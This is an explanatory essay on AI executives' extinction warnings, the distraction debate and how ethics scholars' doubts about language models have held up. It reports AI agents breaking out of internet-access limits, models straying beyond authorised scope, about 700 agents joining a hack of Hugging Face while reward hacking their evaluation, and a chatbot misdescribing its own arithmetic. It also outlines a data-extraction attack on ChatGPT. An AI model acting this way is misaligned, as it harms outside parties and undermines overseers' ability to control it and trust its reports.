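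The timing of Altman's warnings doesn't fit well with the claim that they are a sales pitch. He wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI and years before it had anything to sell. By September 2024 OpenAI was selling a great deal, but *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of how AI executives write about AGI, found only one concession to risk in the essay Altman published that month. Little more than a week after the essay, OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion.

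In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that he had mostly talked about risks because that gave him more leverage, and because companies that talk about benefits "can come off like propagandists". This shows that he thinks about how his warnings sound, but it does not show that he invents them, though a skilled propagandist would also say what he said.

When companies address investors, they mostly sell AI's promise. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, wrote that a major part of SpaceX's pitch for its June 2026 share offering depended on the claim that the industry was about to create AGI. In the belief system she describes, such a machine would solve humanity's problems, so building it is both a moral duty and a superb investment. Bender and Hanna can answer that doomers vouch for the same machine, and the two stories do share a premise. But some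 of the people who profit most from the promise want the doomers to be quiet. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies buy, so he gains from nearly anything that raises spending on AI. In January 2026, Slashdot quoted him as saying on a podcast that the "doomer narrative" was "not helpful to the industry". By May he was attributing some chief executives' apocalyptic warnings to a "God complex", according to Ma (2026), in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’*.

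Conduct that costs a company money is better evidence of its sincerity than speeches, and here the record is mixed. Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic withdrew the pledge as competition made pausing expensive, which is when such a pledge matters most. Someone who believes that AI might kill everyone could still argue that a careful company gains nothing by falling behind careless ones. But that argument would excuse almost anything a company did, so outsiders cannot tell from Anthropic's conduct whether its warnings are sincere.

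OpenAI's conduct that summer suggests otherwise. After the Hugging Face hack in July 2026, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in August. It stopped more work in September, after an agent in a training run got past the limits on its internet access. Then it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

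Some people will read "too dangerous to release" as a repeat of GPT-2, but few business customers are likely to, since OpenAI was reporting a fault in its product, which had done things nobody had authorised. The company also had reasons for caution other than fear of extinction. A senator had opened an investigation of the Hugging Face hack, and fear of lawsuits could produce the same pauses.

### Rules that shut out rivals

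Critics mean two different things when they say that companies use the warnings to shape regulation. Some, like Deborah Raji in Politico's reporting, expect strict rules such as licences, which rich companies can afford and newcomers cannot. Bender and Hanna complained instead that the voluntary commitments AI companies made to President Biden in 2023 were "toothless". Scroll.in's review of their book summarised their view as that fantasies of doom and paradise dominate the debate and let companies keep control of AI's development. We would expect companies to campaign for binding law if Raji is right, but to praise regulation in general while resisting specific rules if Bender and Hanna are right.

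The lobbying record fits Bender and Hanna's argument better. Altman asked the Senate for AI licensing in May 2023. A month later, Time reported that OpenAI had privately lobbied the European Union in 2022 to keep general-purpose systems such as its own out of the AI Act's "high-risk" category. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans from developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. That threshold would have put the burden on the richest companies and spared small ones. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it.

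Gizmodo's *Jensen Huang Is Begging You to Stop Being So Negative About AI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Silicon Valley firms had put more than $100 million into new political committees to promote AI before the 2026 midterm elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch the largest of them. According to a reposted *Transcript*, Whittaker told a 2023 summit about "billions of dollars in lobbying" and a media campaign by the big technology companies. Her figure is imprecise, but she was right that the industry spends far more on opposing regulation than on asking for it.

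The strict-rules version of the capture claim could still be right. Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* that OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation on 9 September 2026. The effect on smaller rivals will depend on who has to comply, and a national law may also appeal to a company that faces different rules in every state. Huang has made the capture claim too, asking why executives talk to governments about rules that "suffocate startups". He and investors who say the same, such as Marc Andreessen, have an obvious interest in there being no rules.

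The pause letter prompted a rival account of motives, and the suspicion about Musk was one version of it. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, a blog post from March 2023, complained that a halt would mainly hurt OpenAI and help its competitors, including several whose employees had signed the letter. The letter is unlikely to have been designed both to advertise OpenAI and to attack it.

### Do readers forget present harms?

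The distraction claim is the easiest to test, and the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. If the claim holds for individuals, people who have just read about extinction should worry less about biased software or lost jobs than people who have not.

Hoes and Gilardi ran three preregistered online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group on AI's existential risks, one on its immediate risks and one on its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the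 New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how great their impact would be.

Reading about extinction made people more worried about it. On a five-point scale, their rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their rating of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 in the first experiment and by a statistically shaky 0.12 in the third. Across all the groups in the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

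In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After an adjustment for the number of hypotheses, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold. This is the study's best evidence for distraction, but the third experiment, which was larger, did not reproduce it and found a small, non-significant rise of 0.11. Hoes and Gilardi describe the effects on immediate harms as mixed and say they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is more cautious than their title.

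Safety advocates have been less careful. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, cites the experiments and says the distraction claim "simply is not true". But the participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, whereas the critics were complaining about months of coverage. The rating scales also let participants score every risk highly, while a legislator with one free afternoon or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reads the study more narrowly, as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open whether institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention are affected. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes herself said only that the long-term debate does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

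### Headlines, grants and legislators' time

No one has run an experiment on how the warnings affect institutions, so the evidence consists of counts. These cannot show what would have happened without the warnings, but they can rule out some of the worst outcomes people feared.

Extinction has not dominated press coverage of AI's harms. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) examined 16,312 English-language news articles from 27 countries that reported negative effects of AI between January 2022 and October 2024. About half (50.6%) covered harms to society, such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9% covered legal harms and rights, including privacy and discrimination. Existential risks appeared in 7.24%, and environmental harm, which the critics particularly wanted covered, in only 1.86%. A language model classified the articles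 and made many errors, and averages over almost three years can hide the spike in extinction coverage in spring 2023.

Grants to ethics organisations didn't stop either. In August 2023, after the months of heaviest coverage, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, up from $570,000 over five years in 2021. DAIR received $1.1 million over two years, after an earlier grant of $1 million over three years. Both organisations have famous founders, and grants take months to arrange, so these are limited evidence of how the coverage affected funding. Buolamwini still argued that October that playing down existing harms "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

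She had a point about the British government. At its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and the other dealt with democracy, human rights and fairness. Biden's executive order, signed the same week, was broader and addressed bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the most powerful models.

American state governments have paid little attention to extinction. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, read all 18 reports that state AI committees had published and compared them with a collection of research on AI risks. Discrimination and toxic content came up in 61% of the reports. None mentioned AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, although 48% of the research documents did. Cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm came up in 13% of the reports, compared with 57% of the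 research documents.

Migineishvili and colleagues counted any mention, however brief, so a high figure doesn't prove that a state took discrimination seriously. They found that the committees wrote about risks in much less depth than benefits, and for agriculture listed only benefits. On this evidence, hopes of growth and cheaper services are what compete with present harms for state legislators' attention. That supports part of the critics' complaint about hype, but the hype here is optimism about AI rather than alarm.

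*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and finds most of them unsupported. One step is that talk of extinction increased hype and investment, but the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT increased both investment and worry. Even if the warnings did bring in investment, that would not show that the investment kept anyone from dealing with present harms.

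Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who are based largely at advocacy organisations, report that campaigners' messages about existential risk have not produced sustained public mobilisation. They found that concern rises more in response to messages about jobs, relationships or mental health.

Company executives have also made the distraction argument. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said in November 2023 that speculative predictions should not crowd out "proximate challenges". Meta gave away its models and had reason to fear rules aimed at powerful models. Anyone who doubts Altman's warnings because of his commercial interest should have the same doubts about Clegg's dismissal of them.

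### People with less to sell

Altman and Amodei run AI companies, so it is easy to suggest that their warnings are a sales pitch. That is harder to suggest of Hinton, who resigned from Google, and Whittaker attributed a different motive to him. She called his interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour" and said she had not seen him support Gebru, Mitchell or her when they came into conflict with Google. He had also told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Whittaker took this as the view of a rich man with investments in AI start-ups who feared a world in which "men like me would not be the most powerful entities". If she is right that Hinton stayed silent at Google, it is fair to criticize his priorities. Her account of his motives is a guess, and it is difficult to think of anything he could do that would disprove it.

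A more specific charge is that academics are "financially beholden" to Silicon Valley. Industry does fund much university research in AI. But signatories such as Yoshua Bengio were asking the companies to stop their most valuable work for six months, which is unlikely to please a sponsor. Both sides also have financial ties to the industry. When Mitchell criticised the letter, she was chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models.

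Some employees have risked or given up money when they left AI companies and warned about the technology. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said that it would not enforce such agreements. That June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public. The dangers they listed included entrenched inequality, misinformation and human extinction. NDTV reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026, before his shares had vested, and warned that AI could kill all humans.

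People who resign may still gain attention, or a new job at a safety organisation, and someone can give up a fortune for a mistaken belief. Bender and Hanna could also say that these employees had absorbed their employers' hype, but that would be a claim about the employees' judgement, not about selling. The agreements are evidence against a deliberate distraction. *Examining Popular Arguments* points out that they suggest OpenAI wanted to restrict discussion of every kind of harm. A company that was using extinction to hide its other faults would have had little reason to buy the silence of people who wanted to talk about extinction.

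## How have ethics scholars' doubts about language models aged?

The charge that AI companies sell hype depends partly on what their products can do. If a chatbot only strings likely words together, people who fear that its successors will seize control have misunderstood it. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors raised such doubts in works published between 2020 and 2025. Their predictions of harm have mostly held up, but their statements about what language models would be unable to do have held up badly. Their arguments about what "understanding" means, which no benchmark can settle, are roughly as unresolved as they were in 2020.

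### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), objected to colleagues who wrote that language models "understand" or "comprehend" text. They define form as whatever people can observe of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a link between form and something outside language, written as a relation M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, the purposes for which people speak. M contains every pair (e, i) in which people can use e to convey i, and to understand is to get from e to i. They use "language model" to mean a system that learns only by predicting strings. Because its training data contains expressions but no intents, they argue that it has nothing from which to learn the pairing, however much text it reads.

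They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and chat by telegraph over an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at statistics, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well, because a chatty reply only has to be coherent. Next, A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, but B used to answer similarly worded messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A is satisfied, but only because she reads meaning into the reply. Finally, a bear chases A, and she begs for a way to make a weapon out of some sticks. To help her, the octopus would have to connect words with things, which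 it can't do. Bender and Koller write that it would fail the test here if the bear had not eaten A before she noticed the deception.

In their 2020 paper "Climbing towards NLU", Emily Bender and Alexander Koller asked GPT-2 what someone chased by a bear should do with some sticks. One completion advised strapping the sticks to one's chest and running away. They also asked it to continue "Three plus five equals". In five attempts it answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They concluded in an appendix that the sum was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

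Bender and Koller limited their claim in ways that later readers often missed. It does not cover a system that also learns from photographs matched with text, or from sentence pairs that people have labelled to show how one relates to the other. When colleagues pointed out that the Java code on GitHub includes unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with its correct outputs, Bender and Koller accepted that a learner equipped to use the tests might pick up some meaning. They also admitted that it would seem to contradict them if a model trained only to predict text in two separate languages learned to translate between them as well as a system trained on translations. But they said they might conclude instead that accurate translation does not require understanding, which means that almost no performance could refute their argument.

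*To Dissect an Octopus*, a commentary on the debate, traces the paper to a 2018 Twitter argument and notes that it won the best thematic paper award at its conference. Weil's 2023 profile of Bender in New York Magazine introduced the octopus thought experiment to a general audience.

### What *Stochastic Parrots* claimed

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave the dispute its slogan, but it is mostly about other things. Bender and her colleagues asked whether language models could be too big, and began with the resources the models use. Citing Dario Amodei and a colleague, then at OpenAI, they wrote that the computing power used to train the largest models had grown 300,000-fold in six years. They thought it unjust that people in the Maldives and Sudan, who suffer most from climate change, should bear the environmental harm of ever larger English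 models when nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues also criticized the training data. OpenAI had assembled GPT-2's text by following links from Reddit, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were under 30. Filters could make this imbalance worse. Developers of one large dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, which excluded pornography but also, the paper argued, much of what gay and transgender people write for one another. The researchers warned that a collection too big to document would do harm that nobody could trace, and that models would preserve old attitudes because even large companies could not afford to retrain them often enough.

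They also thought the field was wasting effort. If a model could "cheat its way" through tests of understanding, researchers might learn nothing about how to build a machine that understands. They then described the language model as a "stochastic parrot", "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", and warned that people would mistake its output for the words of someone accountable for them. They expected bias and abuse, machine-written term papers, fake personas on extremist message boards, confident mistranslations, and leaks of personal information from the training data.

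In 2021, Bender and colleagues wrote that language models of this type had kept improving as they grew. They did not predict an end to this progress, and they expected companies to keep enlarging the models for as long as it worked. But they also wrote that a language model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world". This went further than the 2020 octopus paper, in which Bender and Koller had denied that a text-only system could connect words with things. The 2021 claim was that a language model lacks a particular kind of internal machinery, which researchers can look for.

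### Dissent from language researchers

Samuel Bowman, then a language researcher at New York University, answered both papers within months of the second. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) called Bender and Koller's main claim "sound and important" under their definition of meaning, but added that it implies nothing about how well a model will perform on tasks that take place entirely in language. Under that definition, a translation program that consulted a rich internal model of the world for every sentence would still be working without meaning if it had built that model from text alone. Colleagues were citing Bender and Koller's paper as though it had shown that existing models must perform badly.

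He also questioned the evidence in *Stochastic Parrots* that "no actual language understanding is taking place". Some of it came from test sets that researchers had built by using weaker models to filter out the easy questions. A model's score on such a set is weak evidence of its ability, because anyone can make a system score zero by testing it only on questions it gets wrong.

Bowman's broader complaint was about out-of-date evidence. He looked at ten papers on the weaknesses of pretrained models, all from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and the typical gap between a model's release and the paper on its faults was nearly three years. On one test of common-sense reasoning, Google's 2018 model BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a close relative from 2020, scored 96%.

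Bowman thought that understating what models can do hurt both camps. A company that uses a biased system can see that it works. If researchers say it doesn't, the company has little reason to believe them when they correctly say that it discriminates. People who understate what models can do will also be slow to prepare for more powerful ones, and Bowman devoted a section to the arguments about catastrophe. He later went to work on safety at Anthropic, and a critic could call his paper an early sign of where his sympathies lay. But he thanked both the bias researcher Deborah Raji and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano for conversations, and Bender and Koller had thanked him for conversations too.

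In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman, Bowman and colleagues surveyed NLP researchers for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They received 480 completed surveys and analysed the 327 from people who had published at least two papers at the main conferences in the previous three years, about 5% of those eligible. Americans were heavily overrepresented. One question asked whether some model trained only on text, with enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". According to The Decoder, 51% agreed.

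The question made it easy to say yes, since it asked about any possible model and any non-trivial sense of understanding, but half of these specialists still said no. Bender's view was common in her field six months before ChatGPT. The field also largely shared the complaints in *Stochastic Parrots* about model size. In The Decoder's summary, 72% thought that researchers focused too much on scale, and 60% worried about the carbon footprint of training. Only 17% thought that scaling up existing methods would solve almost every important problem. Yet 36% found it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Each participant chose a charity to receive $10. GiveWell's fund, which is popular with effective altruists, received $1,650, and Gebru's institute received $1,140.

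### From "don't be impressed" to *The AI Con*

While Michael and colleagues were preparing that survey, the New York Times Magazine ran an article by Steven Johnson on GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020. Picciano (2022), in the blog post *Artificial Intelligence Is Mastering Language!*, picked out Johnson's phrase "mind-boggling fluency". Bender answered Johnson with an essay, urging readers in its title to resist the urge to be impressed. New Savanna (2022), a blog that also questioned Johnson's article, linked to her reply. Her advice follows from the octopus story, in which fluent messages fool A because she supplies the meaning herself. A better model can't refute this advice, because it is about how to read. But a reader who never counts good output as evidence will be slow to notice when a system has become useful or dangerous.

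Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con* goes further. Its publisher's blurb answers "LOL" to whether AI will put authors and artists out of business, and "definitely not" to whether computers are about to outdo people at everything. In the book, they argue that AI is unlikely to take most people's jobs but will make many of them worse. This forecast is at least as much about employers as about software, since they expect managers to use AI to justify lower pay and closer supervision.

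### Has anyone found understanding inside a model?

The best evidence against the "any model of the world" sentence comes from research that looks inside models. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The network learned to predict legal moves, and the researchers could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered that activity to flip a piece, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board. The network had learned only from strings, but it had built a model of the small world they described and used that model to make its predictions.

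*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the rough size of the answer, another works out the last digit exactly, and together they give 95. No one had taught the model this method. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described the textbook method of carrying the one. Bender could fairly cite that answer as plausible text with little relation to what the model did, but the model did perform real arithmetic.

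Other researchers have found internal models that are badly wrong. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained a network on taxi routes through New York. It gave valid directions almost every time, but its answers implied a street map with many roads that do not exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%. Good performance can hide a poor grasp of the subject, as sceptics had always said, although even this network had some internal map of the city.

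None of this settles the 2020 argument. Bender and Koller had already argued that a network's internal states are neither meanings nor intents, because nothing connects them to the world. On that view, an Othello board inside a network is still a pattern that people interpret. Their argument is close to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions by following a rule book. Philosophers have disagreed about Searle's argument since 1980 without expecting an experiment to decide it.

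Sam Altman answered the charge that language models are parrots by tweeting, "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u." Horgan's *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School* quotes the tweet as an example of denigrating humans. Bender and Koller had already given a better answer, that people do not learn language the way models do. Dutch children who like German television don't pick up German from it, and toddlers learn a word from someone who is looking at the same object but not from a voice behind a screen. This is good evidence about how children learn, but it does not rule out other ways of learning.

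Companies now train chatbots on images, on people's ratings of answers, and on whether the chatbots' code runs. Such systems are no longer "pure" language models as the 2020 paper defines them, so their successes do not refute the paper, and nobody can cite it to show that ChatGPT or Claude understands nothing.

### What the models went on to do

The claim about three plus five was already wrong when Bender and Koller presented it at a conference in July 2020. In late May, Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI had published *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3. The model had learned only by predicting text, but given a few worked examples, it got all of the paper's two-digit additions right and about 80% of the three-digit ones. Bender and Koller could not have known this when they ran their test on a smaller model in December 2019, and their main argument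 does not need the appendix. But the appendix is the one place where they said exactly what a text-only model could never do.

Any popular chatbot now gives sensible advice about bears, which the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment could not do. Problems whose answers are not on the internet provide more telling evidence, because Bender and Koller had argued that an octopus without meaning could keep up only by memorising infinitely many replies.

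FrontierMath is a set of unpublished research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. QbitAI (September 2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reported that the best score on its hardest tier was about 5% in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% fourteen months later. The scores are not strictly comparable because Epoch corrected the problems in between and cut their number from 50 to 43. OpenAI also paid for much of the benchmark and has seen many of the problems. But on 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check line by line. The Next Web, in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, noted that the results without such proofs may contain errors.

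"Haphazardly" is not a good description of a system that can finish two days of skilled programming. The usual measure for software is METR's "time horizon", the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though METR warned that its tasks don't allow reliable measurement beyond 16 hours.

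Models still fail often. At its 50% horizon, a model fails half the tasks. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set AI agents to work on research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the scientists who had written the papers rejected both results. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", but according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully.

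The complaint that benchmarks mislead has aged much better than the forecasts. In February 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of coding ability, and found that models had seen some of the problems in training. It also found that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined had faulty tests that rejected correct answers. Scores also depend on the software used to run the model. The ARC Prize Foundation (September 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 62.7% on a set of interactive puzzles when it used the same software for every company's model, and 99.9% with software that included features OpenAI had designed. Benchmark errors can also understate a model's ability, as the faulty coding tests did.

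### The harms, one by one

*Stochastic Parrots* predicted that machines would write term papers, and teachers have complained about this since ChatGPT came out. It also predicted AI personas on social media. In 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich admitted that they had used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments in a Reddit debating forum, without telling its members, to measure how persuasive the comments were.

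Bloomberg's *OpenAI's GPT is a Recruiter's Dream Tool. Tests Show There's Racial Bias* (March 2024) reported a test in which GPT-3.5 ranked equally qualified fictional job candidates. For a financial analyst job, candidates with names common among Black Americans were the least likely to be ranked first. Companies have retrained their models many times since, so the result may not hold for every current system. It is still the kind of harm the paper described, and employers were already adopting language models for this use.

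The prediction about leaks came true. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues report spending about $200 on an attack that asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. After a while it stopped and began printing passages of its training data, including people's contact details.

The paper's warning about accountability was its most original and may be its best. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discount after his flight. When he sued, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in February 2024 and made the airline pay. In far worse cases, families had gone to court by November 2025 claiming that chatbots had led relatives into delusion or suicide, and Bloomberg had run a long report called *The Chatbot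 Delusions*. Whatever the courts decide, people took generated text for the words of someone who knew and cared about them, as Bender and colleagues expected.

*Stochastic Parrots* has a more mixed record on energy. It cited an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for a better design, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than fifty times what an average person causes in a year. Weeks after the paper was presented, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), mostly at Google, wrote in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* that the figure was 88 times too high. Google had an interest in a lower figure, and Jeff Dean, a co-author of the correction, ran its AI division when it pushed Gebru out in a dispute over *Stochastic Parrots* (Google says she resigned). But the correction came from people who knew how the search had run. The general worry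 about energy use has held up. The International Energy Agency (2025), in *Energy and AI*, put data centres at about 1.5% of world electricity use in 2024 and expected their consumption to more than double by 2030.

The effect on extremist recruitment is hard to judge, because extremist groups do use generated images and text, but nobody has shown that this brings them many more recruits. Models have become more persuasive, though. Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Extremist recruitment, machine-written term papers and false intimacy all become worse problems as models improve, so people worried about them have no reason to hope or insist that the models are weak.

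It's too early to judge the book's forecast about work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, agree with Bender and Hanna about most workers, as their title suggests. But they found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19% below that of their peers, which looks more like lost jobs than worse ones. Research reported by MIT Sloan (September 2026), in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, seems to fit Bender and Hanna's view better. It found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

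The table takes the main claims in order of date.

| Claim | Kind | Evidence to October 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system that learns only from text cannot learn meaning (2020) | Conceptual | Othello network built a board; current chatbots learn from more than text | Depends on the definition of meaning |
| No text-only model can add three and five (2020) | Ability | GPT-3 added two-digit numbers in May 2020 | Wrong |
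| Generated text draws on no model of the world (2021) | Ability | Accurate internal board in one network, false street map in another | Too strong |
| Companies can't retrain often enough to keep up with social change (2021) | Ability | Several new models a year, with access to web search | Mostly wrong |
| High benchmark scores can mislead researchers (2021) | Method | Faulty tests and leaked problems in a leading coding benchmark | Right |
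| Bigger models will cost more energy and money (2021) | Harm | Data centres' electricity use rising fast; one cited estimate 88 times too high | Right in direction |
| Models will repeat the prejudices in their data (2021) | Harm | Name bias in ranking of job candidates | Right |
| People will trust fluent text that nobody answers for (2021) | Harm | Air Canada case; lawsuits over delusions and suicides | Right |
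| Models will leak personal data (2021) | Harm | Contact details extracted from ChatGPT | Right |
| Extremists will recruit with generated text (2021) | Harm | Some use, no measured effect on recruitment | Open |
| AI will make jobs worse more often than it replaces workers (2025) | Harm | No widespread job losses, but fewer young workers in exposed occupations | Open |

### What the sceptics say in 2026

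Bender has not withdrawn the argument. *Media*, her running list of articles and interviews, includes a March 2026 piece with Hanna for the Italian magazine Linkiesta on why ChatGPT seems intelligent but isn't really. IEEE Spectrum interviewed her in June about *Stochastic Parrots*, five years after its publication.

Her emphasis has moved, however, to concerns that have little to do with what a model can or can't do. In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, a lecture at the University of Washington in February, Bender (2026) listed ways in which AI research and sales treat people as less than human, including hidden low-paid labour, the habit of describing minds as computers, and software that supposedly reads character from faces. She asked humanities scholars to speak up about exploited workers and environmental damage, and to be sceptical consumers.

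Other sceptics still dispute what language models can do. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed in September that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. Neither man works in AI ethics, and both have their own reasons for rejecting warnings of extinction. Many language researchers are doubtful too. *Research Community Perspectives on “Intelligence” and Large Language Models*, by Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, surveyed 303 researchers in several fields and found in 2025 that only 29% regarded current language systems as intelligent. Respondents agreed most on generalisation, adaptability and reasoning as marks of intelligence, and the models have improved at all three since then.

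### How safety writers' forecasts have done

People who fear AI have made worse mistakes about dates. Around 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that self-improving AI would most likely take off in about 2020, and that a war fought with nanotechnology would come before 2015. In 2016, years before he warned about extinction, Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would read scans better within five years, but hospitals are still short of radiologists.

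Daniel Kokotajlo, who later resigned from OpenAI, did better in *What 2026 Looks Like*, which he published on LessWrong in August 2021. He foresaw a craze for chatbots, American limits on chip exports to China, and models that do better when they reason in steps. He also expected rival political blocs to have divided the internet between them by now, with AI doing the censorship and propaganda, which has not happened on anything like the scale he described. In 2021 the safety researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict how well models would score on competition mathematics problems. They predicted 12.7% by the middle of 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%, so people who were trying hard to be calibrated and had no stake in either camp also underestimated the models.

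AI safety's most important forecast is that capable systems will pursue goals nobody gave them. Until recently the evidence came mainly from games and laboratory exercises. METR (August 2026) investigated the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July and found that about 700 of some 1,200 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the evaluation would score them. This was large-scale reward hacking in the real world by systems first trained to produce text, but it falls far short of showing that such systems will kill everyone.

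Safety writers have a conceptual claim of their own. Older arguments often featured over-literal machines like the paperclip maker. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, a researcher on AI forecasting, pointed out on LessWrong that GPT-4 clearly understood what people would and would not want, and argued that this should reassure those who had thought human values almost impossible to convey to a machine. Yudkowsky and his allies replied that they had never doubted that a clever machine would know what people want, only that it would care. They had drawn that distinction before, but it means that a model's good answers can't refute their worry, just as they can't refute the octopus argument.

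### What each camp concluded about the other

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that its chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and Google later fired him. Bender argued in the Guardian that human-like programs abuse our empathy and that even Google's engineers are not immune. She saw Lemoine as being like A on the island, imagining a mind behind the text. She and others came to see the fear of superintelligence in the same way, and regarded safety advocates as people who had been fooled by a machine or were helping to sell it.

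Many on the safety side drew the opposite lesson from the same papers. They saw scholars insist that a machine could not do something, then watched a machine do it, and heard the scholars answer that it still did not understand. The label "AI capability deniers" comes from that experience. It fits the appendix about arithmetic and the publisher's blurb for *The AI Con*, but it is unfair to most of *Stochastic Parrots*, whose arguments about data, energy and accountability would apply equally to a machine that understood language.

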